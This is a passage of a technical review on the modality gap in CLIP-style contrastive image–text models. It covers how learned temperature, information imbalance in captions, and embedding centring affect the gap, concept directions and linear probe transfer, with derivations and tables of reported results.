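The paper's sketch of the proof replaces the loss with $e^{-m}$, where $m = \beta(1-\gamma^2)$. This has the same exponential tail as InfoNCE for well-matched pairs. The half-gap then obeys

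$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = -2\beta\gamma\,e^{-\beta(1-\gamma^2)} .$$

For small $\gamma$, the lemma gives $\beta \approx C/\sqrt{\gamma}$ with a constant $C$. Substituting this, and writing $\omega = 1/\sqrt\gamma$, turns the equation into

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt} \approx C\,\omega^2 e^{-C\omega} .$$

Because the exponential falls much faster than $\omega^2$ grows, the right-hand side is at most $Ke^{-c\omega}$ for some constant $K$ and some $c$ slightly smaller than $C$. If $\omega$ grew at the rate $Ke^{-c\omega}$, $e^{c\omega}$ would increase linearly with time. So $\omega$ can grow no faster than $\log(t)/c$, and $\gamma = 1/\omega^2$ can shrink no faster than $c^2/\log(t)^2$.

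If $\gamma$ were exactly proportional to $1/\log(t)^2$, a gap reached after a million units of time would take about 300 million to halve.

The full proof applies the same argument to InfoNCE. It bounds $B$ by its value when every wrong caption scores exactly $\bar\alpha$ below the right one. The condition on $\beta_0$ ensures that wider margins make $B$ smaller, which is not always true at high temperatures.

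CLIP does not meet this condition at the start of training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports batches of 32,768 pairs. With $\beta_0 = 14.3$ and $\gamma_0 = 0.5$, the condition requires a margin of 1.10, but the largest margin that so many pairs can all have is barely above 1. At $\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.41$, a margin of 0.14 is enough. The theorem is therefore more relevant to late training, although even then a single pair of near-duplicate images can violate the assumption.

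### The test on 2,048 pairs

Yaras and colleagues trained a standard CLIP model from scratch for 10,000 steps on 2,048 random image–caption pairs from MS COCO. The gap began to decrease consistently at about step 100. After that, the centroid distance was roughly linear in $1/\log(t)^2$, even though many pairs were still mismatched early in that period. They interpret this as confirming the slow rate and suggesting that the theorem's margin assumption can be relaxed in practice.

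The result agrees with the theorem but would also fit other rates. Between steps 100 and 10,000, $\log(t)^2$ only quadruples, and other functions look almost the same over that range. For example, $1/\sqrt{t}$ plotted against $1/\log(t)^2$ deviates from a straight line by less than 2% of its total range. A gap that closed as $1/\sqrt{t}$ would halve every time training became four times as long, which is far faster than the theorem allows in the long run. A stronger test would also repeat the run at a fixed temperature, to check that the learned temperature causes the slowdown.

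### Other ways of setting the temperature

The rate $1/\log(t)^2$ depends on the choice $\beta = e^\nu$. Yaras and colleagues use the simplified loss $e^{-m}$ to analyze other choices.

If training adjusts $\beta$ directly ($\beta = \nu$), then $d\beta/dt$ loses a factor of $\beta^2$, and the same integration gives

$$\beta^2 = \beta_0^2 + \log\frac{\gamma_0}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma^2-\gamma_0^2}{2} .$$

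Now $\beta$ hardly has to rise while the gap closes. At late times $\beta$ grows like $\log t$, so $\gamma$ shrinks like $e^{-\beta^2}$, or $t^{-\log t}$, which is faster than any fixed power of $t$.

At a constant temperature, a small gap decays as $\exp(-2\beta e^{-\beta}t)$. The paper leaves out the factor of 2 and, by an apparent misprint, puts $t$ inside the inner exponent, which would mean the gap never closes. If $\beta$ changes linearly between two values, the decay is still exponential, at a rate averaged over the schedule. Nearly all of the closing then happens while $\beta$ is lowest, unless the schedule goes below $\beta = 1$, where lowering $\beta$ further reduces the rate.

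These formulas describe late times, so they don't show how long the gap takes to start closing. The table gives the times for the simplified loss, starting from $\tau = 0.07$ with a gap small enough to ignore $\gamma^2$.

| Temperature | Long-run decay of $\gamma$ | Time to halve the gap | Time to halve it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, $\beta = e^\nu$ | $1/\log(t)^2$ | 1.6 million | 3.4 billion |
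| Learned, $\beta = \nu$ | $t^{-\log t}$ | 39,000 | 40,000 |
| Fixed at 0.07 | Exponential | 39,000 | 39,000 |

A fixed temperature helps close the gap only if it is high enough. At $\tau = 0.01$ the decay is still exponential, but halving the gap would take about $10^{41}$ units of time. This is why Chowers and colleagues could find lasting gaps between free points on a sphere even though they kept the temperature fixed.

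### The lemma and CLIP's own values

Yaras and colleagues do not compare Lemma 3.1 with CLIP's final temperature and gap, so the calculation here is our own. Suppose CLIP starts with $\gamma_0 = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.07$. By the time $\tau$ reaches 0.01, $\beta$ is seven times as high, and the lemma gives

$$7 = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{\gamma}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2-0.25}{4}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma \approx 0.009 .$$

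The offset would then contribute only 0.018 to the centroid distance, but Liang and colleagues measured 0.82. Starting from the larger gap of untrained CLIP ($\gamma_0 = 0.59$) changes the contribution only slightly, to 0.010. If $\gamma$ had fallen only from 0.5 to 0.41, the lemma would put the final temperature at 0.065, but CLIP's temperature fell much further.

Within the model, early mismatches can't explain the difference. They make $B$ negative, so the gap grows and $\beta$ falls, but $B$ cancels from the ratio regardless of its sign. The model therefore moves backwards along the same curve and returns along it once the pairs are matched. Mismatches violate the assumptions of Theorem 3.2 but not those of the lemma.

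The cap on $\beta$ doesn't explain it either. CLIP capped $\beta$ at 100 to keep training stable, but the lemma gives a half-gap of $\gamma = 0.009$ when $\beta$ reaches the cap, and after that matched pairs could only shrink the gap. Some models never reach the cap. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), models trained on two sets of captioned web images (CC3M and CC12M) finished with $\beta$ between 57 and 92. Even at 57, the lemma gives a half-gap of only 0.028.

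A more likely explanation is that the gap and the temperature do not learn at equal rates. If $\nu$ learns $\eta$ times as fast as $\gamma$, the lemma becomes

$$\log\frac{\beta}{\beta_0} = \eta\left[\frac12\log\frac{\gamma_0}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma^2-\gamma_0^2}{4}\right].$$

A fall in $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.41 while $\beta$ rises sevenfold requires $\eta \approx 25$. CLIP's developers used the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its gradients. Parameters with very different gradients therefore move at similar speeds, unlike in gradient flow. These similar speeds alone would not preserve the gap. If $\gamma$ were itself a parameter, Adam would move it about as fast as $\nu$, and it would fall from 0.5 to zero while $\beta$ rose by only about 65%.

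But no single parameter of CLIP sets $\gamma$. The offset is a property of the embeddings, which the encoders compute from millions of weights. Free points show how much this matters. Suppose $n$ matched pairs are arranged symmetrically on a sphere, and each point can change its own offset. The gradient of the average loss for any one point is then only about $1/n$ as large as it would be for a shared offset, but all the pairs still act together on one temperature. Gradient flow gives

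$$\gamma = \gamma_0\left(\frac{\beta_0}{\beta}\right)^{1/n}.$$

With 100 pairs and $\gamma_0 = 0.5$, a sevenfold rise in $\beta$ reduces $\gamma$ only to 0.49. The predicted gap is therefore almost closed if the embeddings share one offset parameter, but almost unchanged if each has its own. Real encoders fall between these cases, because changing one weight moves many embeddings but rarely moves them all equally along the gap. The lemma therefore supports the claim that $\beta$ can grow faster than the gap closes, but it is less useful for predicting how large the remaining gap will be.

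### Gaps measured at learned and fixed temperatures

Yaras and colleagues also trained CLIP models from scratch on MS COCO for 100 epochs, with the temperature either learned or fixed. They averaged each centroid distance over three runs.

| Temperature | Centroid distance after training |
|---|---|
| Learned | 0.294 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 0.669 |
| Fixed at 0.02 | 0.334 |
| Fixed at 0.04 | 0.122 |
| Fixed at 0.07 | 0.033 |
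| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.019 |

Learning the temperature leaves a gap about nine times as large as fixing it at 0.07, as the theory predicts, but much smaller than fixing it at 0.01 from the start. One plausible reason for the smaller gap is that a learned temperature starts high, which gives the gap time to close before $\beta$ becomes too large.

Grassucci and colleagues made the same comparison on four datasets. Replacing the learned temperature with a fixed one reduced the gap from 0.86 to 0.14 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs paired with class labels), from 0.47 to 0.12 on MS COCO, and from 0.29 to 0.19 on the video dataset MSR-VTT. On AV-MNIST, which combines written digits, spoken digits and text labels, it increased the gap slightly, from 0.20 to 0.24.

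The alternative parameterisations narrowed the gap much less than the theory suggests. Yaras and colleagues tried $\beta = \log(1+e^\nu)$, which is almost the same as $\beta = \nu$ at large values, and the gap fell only from 0.294 to 0.284. Reducing the temperature's learning rate to a tenth brought it to 0.268. Under gradient flow, the lower learning rate would make $\gamma$ shrink like $1/\beta^{20}$, so even doubling $\beta$ would practically close the gap. Either $\beta$ did not follow the predicted path in these runs, or something other than the temperature kept the gap open.

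Raising the temperature during training can close a gap that has already formed. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MS COCO in two ways. The final centroid distance was 0.88 with a learned temperature that could not go below 0.01, and 0.02 when they instead raised the temperature gradually from 0.01 to 0.70.

Yaras and colleagues likewise raised the temperature linearly from 0.01 to 0.04 while training from scratch, and ended with a gap of 0.137, close to the 0.122 they found with the temperature fixed at 0.04. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 gave a gap of 0.384, compared with 0.334 at a fixed 0.02. In these runs the gap depended mostly on the final temperature and only a little on the earlier ones. This pattern fits better with a balance in which the remaining mismatched pairs push the modalities apart, the matched pairs pull them together, and the temperature determines where the two forces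 cancel. Slow closing alone would not produce it, because the time spent at each temperature would then matter more.

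## What happens when captions say less than images show

Mismatched pairs stop pushing the modalities apart once training has matched them, so the push lasts only if training can never fully match some pairs. Incomplete captions create such pairs. A photo of a red car under a tree may be captioned "a car", "a red car" or "autumn in the park", and the image encoder has to embed the photo without access to the caption. Schrodi and colleagues call this difference in content between image and caption "information imbalance" and argue that it causes the modality gap.

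The argument starts from the fact that no image embedding can be close to every caption the photo might have had, so the cosines of true pairs stay below 1. Training can then reduce the loss further only through the softmax denominators, by making images less similar to wrong captions. The loss compares images with captions but never with other images, so moving all the images away from all the captions lowers all these similarities.

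That last step is incomplete, because a constant offset cancels in the softmax and leaves only the smaller effective inverse temperature, $\beta(1-\gamma^2)$.

### Two images that share a caption

Suppose a red car and a blue car both have the caption "a car", and the caption's content has a cosine of 0.9 with the red car and 0.7 with the blue one. In the text-to-image half of the loss, the caption appears twice, once with each photo as the right answer. At $\beta = 100$ the softmax gives nearly all the probability to the red car, so the two losses are about 0 and 20, and their average is 10. A half-gap of 0.41 narrows the difference between the cosines from 0.2 to 0.166, which reduces the average to 8.3. The image-to-text loss is log 2 for both photos with or without the gap, because the two captions are identical.

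A higher temperature has the same effect as a gap here. The encoders could also make both cosines 0.8, which would remove the preference for the red car. The table gives the average text-to-image loss for each option, first for the two cars alone and then with 98 unrelated images whose content cosine with the caption is 0.2.

| Arrangement | Two cars alone | With 98 other images |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 0.01$, no gap | 10.0 | 10.0 |
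| $\tau = 0.01$, half-gap 0.41 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| $\tau = 0.1$, no gap | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| $\tau = 1$, no gap | 0.70 | 4.02 |
| $\tau = 0.01$, both cosines 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With the other images present, the best effective $\beta$ is about 9.3, where the loss is 1.19. Reaching that $\beta$ at $\tau = 0.01$ would take a half-gap of 0.95. Equal cosines give a lower loss, log 2, which is the lowest possible when two answers are equally likely.

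Erasing colour from the image embeddings makes the cosines equal, but it also removes information needed to match captions that mention colour. The encoders can keep the colour and still avoid a gap. For example, photos of red cars can lie at 30 degrees on a circle and photos of blue cars at −30 degrees, with the caption "a car" at 0 degrees, "a red car" at 60 and "a blue car" at −60. Every photo then has a cosine of 0.87 with both captions that fit it and 0 with the caption that names the wrong colour. If bicycles have the same arrangement on the opposite side of the circle, in equal numbers, the image and caption centroids both lie at the centre, so the distance between them is zero.

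This arrangement is very nearly optimal at $\beta = 100$. If half the captions name the colour, a photo's cosine should be higher by $\log 2/\beta$, or 0.007, with the caption that names its colour than with the one that omits it. Rotating the captions that name the colour slightly achieves this. The construction extends to several two-valued attributes, although the margins shrink as the number of attributes grows. Missing information therefore limits how closely pairs can align, but it does not by itself make a gap optimal.

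### A gap found by grid search

Schrodi and colleagues report a toy example in which the best arrangement has a gap. They place two images and two captions on a circle and pair each image with its own caption twice and with the other image's caption once, to imitate annotators who focus on different things. A search in steps of 6 degrees put the images at 0 and 42 degrees and the captions at 276 and 126 degrees, which leaves a distance of 1.19 between the image and caption centroids.

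However, the loss in this example depends only on differences between cosines. Each image's usual caption is right twice as often as the other, so the loss is lowest when the usual caption's cosine is higher by $(\log 2)/\beta$. The positions they found give a difference of 0.692, which is $\log 2$ to within the precision of the grid, so the temperature was evidently 1. We can get the same difference with no modality gap by putting each caption on its usual image and spacing the two images 72.1 degrees apart.

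On the 6-degree grid, the nearest spacing is 72 degrees, which gives 0.691. Its loss is less than a millionth higher than the published arrangement's, but that was enough to make the search select the arrangement with the gap. The example shows that when matching is incomplete, an optimal arrangement can have a gap, though equally good arrangements without one also exist.

### Captions with one to five attributes

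The synthetic MAD dataset tests what training does in practice. Its images come from Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with controlled changes of shape. Each image has one of three thicknesses (thickened, thinned or unchanged), one of two sizes (large or small) and one of seven colours. It may also have a swelling, a fracture or both. With ten digits, there are 1,680 possible combinations.

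Both encoders are transformers with six layers and a width of 256. The text encoder accepts eight tokens, exactly enough for the digit, five attributes and two markers. Schrodi and colleagues trained each model for 200 epochs in batches of 128.

We can calculate how ambiguous a caption is by counting the combinations it fits. "5-large-yellow" fits 12 of the 1,680 combinations, while "5-large" fits 84. The table assumes that all combinations are equally common and that the attributes in a caption are chosen at random.

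| Attributes in the caption | Other images in the batch that fit it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.08 |

When several images fit a caption, even a perfect model can't reliably pick the right one. Its average text-to-image loss therefore can't go below about 1.65 when captions include only one attribute, compared with 0.05 when they include all five.

Schrodi and colleagues measured the gap using centroid distance and their Relative Modality Gap. Across embedding sizes, the gap shrank and accuracy on the digits and attributes improved as the captions listed more attributes. When the captions listed all five attributes, training closed the gap even if it was large at the start, so neither the cone effect nor the flatness of the loss preserved it in these models.

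The experiment fits the mismatch account equally well, because adding an attribute to a caption reduces both the imbalance and the number of other images that compete with the true one.

### Why objects outweigh attributes

In the same models, incomplete captions also lead the image encoder to give most weight to whatever captions usually mention, because this gives images the highest average similarity to their captions. That is the main object in ordinary captions and the digit in MAD.

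To measure this object bias, Schrodi and colleagues take the average cosine between images with the same digit and subtract the average between images with different digits. They do the same for the attributes. The bias is half the difference between the two results, and it is positive when the digit influences the embedding more than the attributes do.

One experiment varied how often captions mentioned each attribute, with the digit always present. The left column gives the averages implied by the probabilities used, and the right column gives the range over embeddings with 12, 15 and 18 dimensions.

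| Average attributes per caption | Object bias of the image encoder |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.34 to 0.41 |
| 2.7 | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| 3.9 | 0.29 to 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.14 to 0.22 |

The bias is largest in the first row, even though every digit word and every attribute word is equally common in the dataset as a whole. The bias depends on how reliably a caption names a property when the image has it. When Schrodi and colleagues made another factor, such as colour or thickness, the one that every caption named, the models became biased toward that factor instead. Some bias toward digits remains in the last row, where the captions omit nothing, so imbalance explains only part of the bias.

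### Shortened captions from the web

To test the account on real data, Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models on CC12M, a dataset of about 12 million captioned web images. One model received the full captions, one a random half of each caption, and one a random quarter. Their slides give the example of "A red cat on a tree with yellow leaves", which becomes "cat on a tree with yellow leaves" and then "cat on". The models trained on fuller captions had smaller gaps.

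The model trained on full captions was clearly better at retrieval than the one trained on half captions, but their final validation losses were very similar. Schrodi and colleagues suggest that the half-caption model had adapted to its less certain data by spreading the softmax probabilities more evenly. A model can do this by raising the temperature or widening the modality gap.

They tested this by fine-tuning the full-caption model on quarter captions, either with a learnable temperature or with $\beta$ frozen at about 80. Both models reached a similar spread of probabilities, but the gap grew considerably more in the frozen one, as the formula for the effective $\beta$ predicts. Suppose the half-gap starts at 0.4, giving an effective $\beta$ of 67, and the vaguer captions require 50. A model with a learnable temperature can lower $\beta$ to 60 without changing the gap, whereas the frozen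 model has to widen its half-gap to 0.61.

Schrodi and colleagues argue that the gap may therefore be useful, because the temperature is the same for all items while embeddings can adjust individually. In the constant-offset model, we can let each caption have its own half-gap $\gamma_j$. The softmax over images for caption $j$ then has an effective inverse temperature of

$$\beta\sqrt{(1-\gamma^2)(1-\gamma_j^2)} .$$

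A vague caption such as "cat on" could have a larger offset and a more even softmax than a precise one. The fine-tuning experiment shows that a gap can substitute for temperature overall, but it doesn't test whether vaguer captions have larger offsets.

### Filtered and detailed captions

Web datasets also contain captions that have little to do with their images, and removing those pairs should reduce the imbalance. Schrodi and colleagues compared models trained at four scales on CommonPool, a benchmark for filtering methods. The table gives centroid distances on MS COCO.

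| Scale | Unfiltered | Range over filtering methods |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.733 | 0.346 to 0.519 |
| Medium | 0.773 | 0.482 to 0.702 |
| Large | 0.898 | 0.742 to 0.892 |
| Extra large | 0.875 | 0.849 to 0.862 |

Every filter narrowed the gap, but by very little at the largest scale. Filtering also leaves fewer distinct pairs, and the gap is generally smaller at the smaller scales even without filtering. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the captions' content.

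Schrodi and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models on 7,805 images with dense, closely matched descriptions. The centroid distance on COCO fell from 0.816 to 0.700 for CLIP and from 1.046 to 0.958 for SigLIP. CLIP's top-1 retrieval accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.2%, while SigLIP's barely changed. Both models lost one to two percentage points on ImageNet. A control run on short captions for the same images would show how much of the drop in centroid distance came from the added detail.

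### Gap and accuracy in 112 pretrained models

Schrodi and colleagues found that, across 112 pretrained models, those with larger gaps tended to perform better at ImageNet classification and COCO retrieval. If imbalance increases the gap and reduces accuracy, they should have performed worse. The correlation was weaker when the gap was measured by the Relative Modality Gap than by centroid distance.

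Model size, embedding size and training data confound this comparison, because they affect accuracy far more than the gap does. To control for data, Schrodi and colleagues compared models trained on the same dataset. Five datasets and two tasks gave ten correlations for each measure of the gap. Seven were negative, as expected, for the relative measure, and six for centroid distance. Most were not statistically significant, and ten coin tosses produce at least seven heads 17% of the time.

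Among models trained on the DataComp-1B dataset, a larger gap went with better retrieval on COCO. This pooled correlation can be misleading because the group mixed ordinary CLIP models with CLIPA models, which pair larger encoders with smaller images and shorter captions. Within each type, the correlation between the relative measure and retrieval was negative (−0.67 and −0.60), though again not significant.

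The gap may also have little direct effect on these benchmarks. Grassucci and colleagues find that it doesn't matter for tasks that depend on relative rankings, such as retrieval. Zero-shot classification also ranks captions for each image, and a constant offset leaves that ranking unchanged.

### A few coordinates carry most of the gap

Schrodi and colleagues also compared the image and text means of CLIP and SigLIP one coordinate at a time. Most coordinates had almost the same mean in both modalities, but a few differed greatly, and two were enough to separate images from texts perfectly. The few that differed were also by far the largest coordinates of the image or text embeddings, and some varied a lot in one modality but hardly at all in the other.

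They conjecture that the model gives up alignment in a few dimensions to push the modalities apart while the rest stay aligned. A constant offset needs only one direction, but that direction doesn't have to lie along a coordinate axis. The loss uses only dot products, which stay the same if we rotate all the embeddings together, so it is the same whether the offset lies along one coordinate or is spread across all 512. The concentration in a few coordinates must therefore come from the encoders or the optimiser. Adam is a possible cause, since it scales each parameter's update separately.

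The hyperplane theory in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* allows some coordinates to be used by only one modality. An image attribute that captions never mention could occupy a dimension the two hyperplanes don't share, and the paper proves that pairs then cannot align perfectly even at the optimum. But the paper doesn't derive the hyperplanes from what the captions omit.

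### Gaps between encoders with the same information

Fahim and colleagues found a gap between two encoders trained on identical photographs, where there is no information imbalance. Schrodi and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds and gave both encoders the same initial weights. In a second version, they added an imbalance by randomly cropping the second encoder's copy of each image half the time. They evaluated both versions on uncropped pairs.

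| Training images | Centroid distance | Relative Modality Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0 | 0.007 |
| Identical copies | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| Second copy sometimes cropped | 0.265 | 0.149 |

Cropping made the centroid distance more than four times as large, although both versions matched every pair correctly. The small gap without cropping is hard to interpret, because two encoders with the same weights and inputs receive the same updates from a symmetric loss and would never separate in exact arithmetic. Something must have broken the symmetry, perhaps rounding errors. The starting value of 0.007 also suggests a small numerical difference, because identical embeddings would give zero.

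In another control, Schrodi and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of free points at random in eight dimensions and optimised them directly. The Relative Modality Gap fell from 0.499 to 0.006, and they conclude that the contrastive loss can close the gap. But two sets of 1,000 independent random points have nearly the same centroid (about 0.04 apart), so this run shows that the loss can match pairs but doesn't test whether it can bring two separate clusters together. Chowers and colleagues did start from separate clusters, and the gap remained at low temperatures even though each point had exactly one correct partner, so a gap can persist when no information is missing.

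In Mager and colleagues' experiment with digit encoders, the same random process distorted both copies of each digit, so neither encoder had systematically more information. A large gap still opened at low temperatures. A gap can evidently form when each input contains something the other lacks, even if neither modality is richer. In their slides, Schrodi and colleagues describe imbalance broadly, as information unique to each modality, and the digit results support their account under that definition. Cropping both copies of each photograph independently would show whether a one-sided loss of information has any additional effect.

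Temperature determines whether the missing information produces a large gap. With the same distortions, the digit encoders barely separated at higher temperatures, and Mager and colleagues nearly closed CLIP's gap on COCO by raising the temperature without changing the captions. Information imbalance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. At low temperatures it widens the gap, probably by a lot in CLIP, because incomplete captions leave some pairs mismatched however long training continues.

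## How the gap affects concept directions and linear probes

Two different arrangements can produce the same distance between the image and text centroids. In one, all images are shifted from their captions by the same vector, and each concept has the same direction in both modalities. In the other, individual concepts have different directions in images and text. Subtracting each modality's mean removes the shift in the first arrangement but does not align the concept directions in the second, so the difference matters to anyone who reads concepts from CLIP.

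### An offset and a rotation

Suppose all images lie 0.8 north of their captions on a plane, and adding green to a scene moves both its photo and its caption 0.3 east. This gap is a pure offset, so "green" has the same direction in both modalities even though the gap is large. Now suppose images and captions have the same mean, but the green concept is rotated between modalities, so adding green moves photos east and captions north-east. The distance between the means is zero, but the two directions for green have a cosine of only 0.71.

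Difference-of-means estimates separate the two cases. In the constant-offset model, the text direction for green is

$$\overline{y}_{\text{green}} - \overline{y} = \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,\big(\overline{v}_{\text{green}} - \overline{v}\big),$$

where $\overline{v}$ is the average content of all the captions and $\overline{v}_{\text{green}}$ that of the green ones. The offset of $-\gamma$ occurs in both means and cancels. In images the offset of $+\gamma$ cancels in the same way. The factor $\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ shortens both differences but doesn't turn them, so the two estimates have a cosine of 1 at any gap size if the content agrees. A lower cosine must come from a rotation, from sampling noise, or from images and captions that differ in something besides green.

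### Text embeddings used as directions

A simpler way to get a direction for green is to embed the word "green" and use the result as it is, but this direction includes the mean text embedding $m$. Suppose $m$ has a squared length of 0.5 and two texts share nothing else. Their embeddings are then $m + e_1$ and $m + e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular to each other and to $m$. The cosine between the two embeddings is 0.5, and subtracting $m$ from both reduces it to 0. The value of 0.5 is realistic because the squared length of the mean is roughly the average cosine between texts, which Liang and colleagues measured at 0.51 for CLIP's text transformer.

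The mean also lowers the cosine similarity of true matches. If the image direction for green coincides with the specific part of the text embedding of "green", its cosine with the raw text embedding is only $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71. Adding the raw text embedding to an image embedding to make the image greener moves it as far toward the text centroid as toward green.

Ranking captions for a single image avoids the problem, since the term $x\cdot m$ is the same for every caption. Methods that add embeddings together don't have this protection. SpLiCE, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rewrites an image embedding as a weighted sum of text embeddings for words and two-word phrases. Its vocabulary contains 10,000 common words and 5,000 phrases from web captions. The weights $w$ minimise

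$$\|Cw - z\|^2 + 2\lambda\sum_i w_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0,$$

where the columns of $C$ are the word embeddings, $z$ is the image embedding, and $\lambda$ penalises large weights so that most of them become zero. A typical image keeps 5 to 20 words.

With a constant offset and no centring, adding word embeddings with positive weights can't approximate an image embedding well. Every word has an offset of $-\gamma$ and the image has $+\gamma$, so adding words only builds up an offset of the wrong sign. If one word has exactly the content of the image, its cosine with the image is 0.66 at $\gamma = 0.41$. If the content is an equal mixture of perpendicular words, the best combination of those words reaches only 0.40 for four words and 0.09 for sixteen, although the content matches perfectly. The cosine falls because the offsets add up in proportion to the number of words, while the perpendicular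 contents add up only in proportion to its square root.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the mean COCO image embedding from every image embedding and the mean vocabulary word embedding from every word embedding, then rescale the results to length one. To recover an ordinary CLIP embedding from the weights, they add the image mean back and rescale again. Images and words need separate means, and each mean should come from items like the ones in use. A mean over full captions could leave an offset if the embeddings of single words are centred elsewhere. Without centring, all three of their measures got worse: classification accuracy on CIFAR-100, the cosine between original and reconstructed embeddings, and the agreement between the chosen words and human captions. Centring is still current practice. For instance, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors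 of Vision Models* (2026) averages the text embeddings of several captions per concept and then centres images and concepts as SpLiCE does.

A shared mean can also make embeddings look more additive than they are. To test whether CLIP is linear, Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank canvas and approximated the embedding of the combined picture by a weighted sum of the two separate embeddings. On ImageNet the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, and the cosine between the sum and the true embedding was 0.76. They don't mention centring the embeddings for this test. If the shared mean gave any two images a cosine of 0.5, two pictures unrelated to the combined one would still get weights of 0.33 each, and their weighted sum would have a cosine of 0.58 with the combined picture's embedding. The measured values are higher, so they do support additivity, but 0.58 is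 a fairer baseline for the cosine than zero.

Even with centring, SpLiCE's reconstructions often have no higher cosine similarity to the original embeddings than reconstructions from a vocabulary of random vectors. Yet the classification accuracy of SpLiCE's reconstructions is close to CLIP's. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to parts of the embedding that carry no meaning, such as the effects of lighting or camera angle. The same pattern would appear if concepts had different directions in image embeddings than in text embeddings.

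At $\gamma = 0.41$, the offset also raises cosines within a modality by 0.34 relative to cosines across modalities. This makes the two hard to compare, yet some classifiers that learn from a few examples mix them. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) examines the common view that such differences reveal badly placed image embeddings. SigLIP, which learns only from image–text pairs, and SigLIP2, which also has a training objective on images alone, had nearly the same distributions of image–image and image–text cosines.

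They recommend comparing images along the directions that matter for the task. On photos of cats and dogs, ranking images by their raw cosine with another image gave a retrieval score of 87.1, compared with 99.3 when ranking by cosine with a text. The image-to-image score was even lower, at 81.8, for DINOv2, an image model that has no text encoder and so no modality gap. The raw cosine is also affected by differences between the photos other than the animal. With 16 labelled photos per class, image-based classification with CLIP was 99.7% accurate. A linear probe generalises this approach by learning the relevant direction from labels.

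### Moving a probe from images to text

A probe trained on images can be applied to text, since both have the same number of coordinates. In the constant-offset model, its score for an image is

$$f(x) = \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;w\cdot u + a\gamma + b .$$

Here $w$ holds the weights on the content, $a$ is the weight along the gap vector, and $b$ is the bias. All images have the same value $\gamma$ along the gap, so $a\gamma$ acts as a second bias. The image data determine only the sum $b + a\gamma$, which is the intercept on images. The intercept on text is $b - a\gamma$. Transfer to text therefore depends on how training divides the image intercept between $a$ and $b$, even though this division does not affect accuracy on images.

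For every image, the gradient for $a$ is $\gamma$ times the gradient for $b$. If both start from zero, ordinary gradient descent gives $a = \gamma b$. Equal quadratic penalties on $a$ and $b$ lead to the same division, because it gives the smallest $a^2 + b^2$ for a given sum $b + a\gamma$. The text intercept as a share of the image intercept is then

$$\frac{b - a\gamma}{b + a\gamma} = \frac{1-\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2},$$

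which is 71% at $\gamma = 0.41$.

The share depends on how the probe is fitted. If the penalty covers the weights but not the bias, the bias supplies the whole intercept, so $a$ is zero and the text intercept is correct. Adam largely evens out differences in gradient size, so when the offset lies along one coordinate, $a$ and $b$ move in equal steps and the share is $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, or 42%. Without a bias, the weight along the gap has to supply the whole intercept, so the intercept changes sign on text.

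The last column of the table shows the effect on a probe for a rare object. On images, the intercept is −3, so the probe gives a probability of 0.05 when the object is absent.

| How the probe is fitted | Text intercept as a share of image intercept | Probability on text without the object |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on weights only | 100% | 0.05 |
| Gradient descent from zero, or equal penalties | 71% | 0.11 |
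| Adam from zero | 42% | 0.22 |
| No bias | −100% | 0.95 |

Adam's result also depends on how the offset is spread over the coordinates. If the offset were split equally among six coordinates, each constant within a modality, Adam would bring the text intercept almost to zero. Ordinary gradient descent would still give 71%, because it treats all directions alike.

The gap doesn't affect a probe's transfer between modalities when the two embeddings in each pair differ only by the offset and the probe's weight along the gap is zero. The weight is zero if the penalty excludes the bias, if each modality's mean is subtracted before training and testing, or if the probe doesn't need an intercept. Choosing the class with the highest score is also unaffected when the intercepts of all the classes change by the same amount.

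Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this result in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*. They assume that every image embedding differs from its caption's embedding by the same vector $g$, that all image embeddings have the same coordinate along $g$, and that the rest of the image embedding averages to zero. The probe is a matrix $W$, without a bias, that minimises the squared error to the mean-centred class labels plus a quadratic penalty on $W$. The loss is then the sum of a term that depends only on the weights perpendicular to $g$ and a term proportional to $\|Wg\|^2$. The minimum therefore has $Wg = 0$, so the probe gives each image and its caption the same scores.

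The probe in the proposition has no bias, which corresponds to the worst row of the table. But because the labels and content are centred, the required intercept is zero, so reversing its sign has no effect. With uncentred labels, the same probe would give wrong scores on text.

### How well the assumptions hold in CLIP

Zhang and colleagues also tested the assumptions on MS COCO. The difference between an image and its own caption had an average length of 1.18 and an average cosine of 0.70 with the gap vector. Its component along the gap is therefore about 0.83 and its perpendicular component about 0.84, so the constant part accounts for only half of the squared length. After the differences are averaged within each object category, the perpendicular component is about 0.30. On ImageNet, where the texts were standard phrases around the class names, it is about 0.56. Rotated concepts would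 produce a component that varies from class to class, but so could backgrounds that photos of a class share and the phrases don't mention.

They report that embeddings have zero mean apart from the gap, because the average over the coordinates was 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.02. In 512 dimensions, however, that standard deviation still allows a mean vector with a length of about 0.45. If images and text share this mean vector, it does no harm, because it acts as a bias that is equally valid for both. Under gradient descent, it would raise the text intercept from 71% to about 75% of the image intercept.

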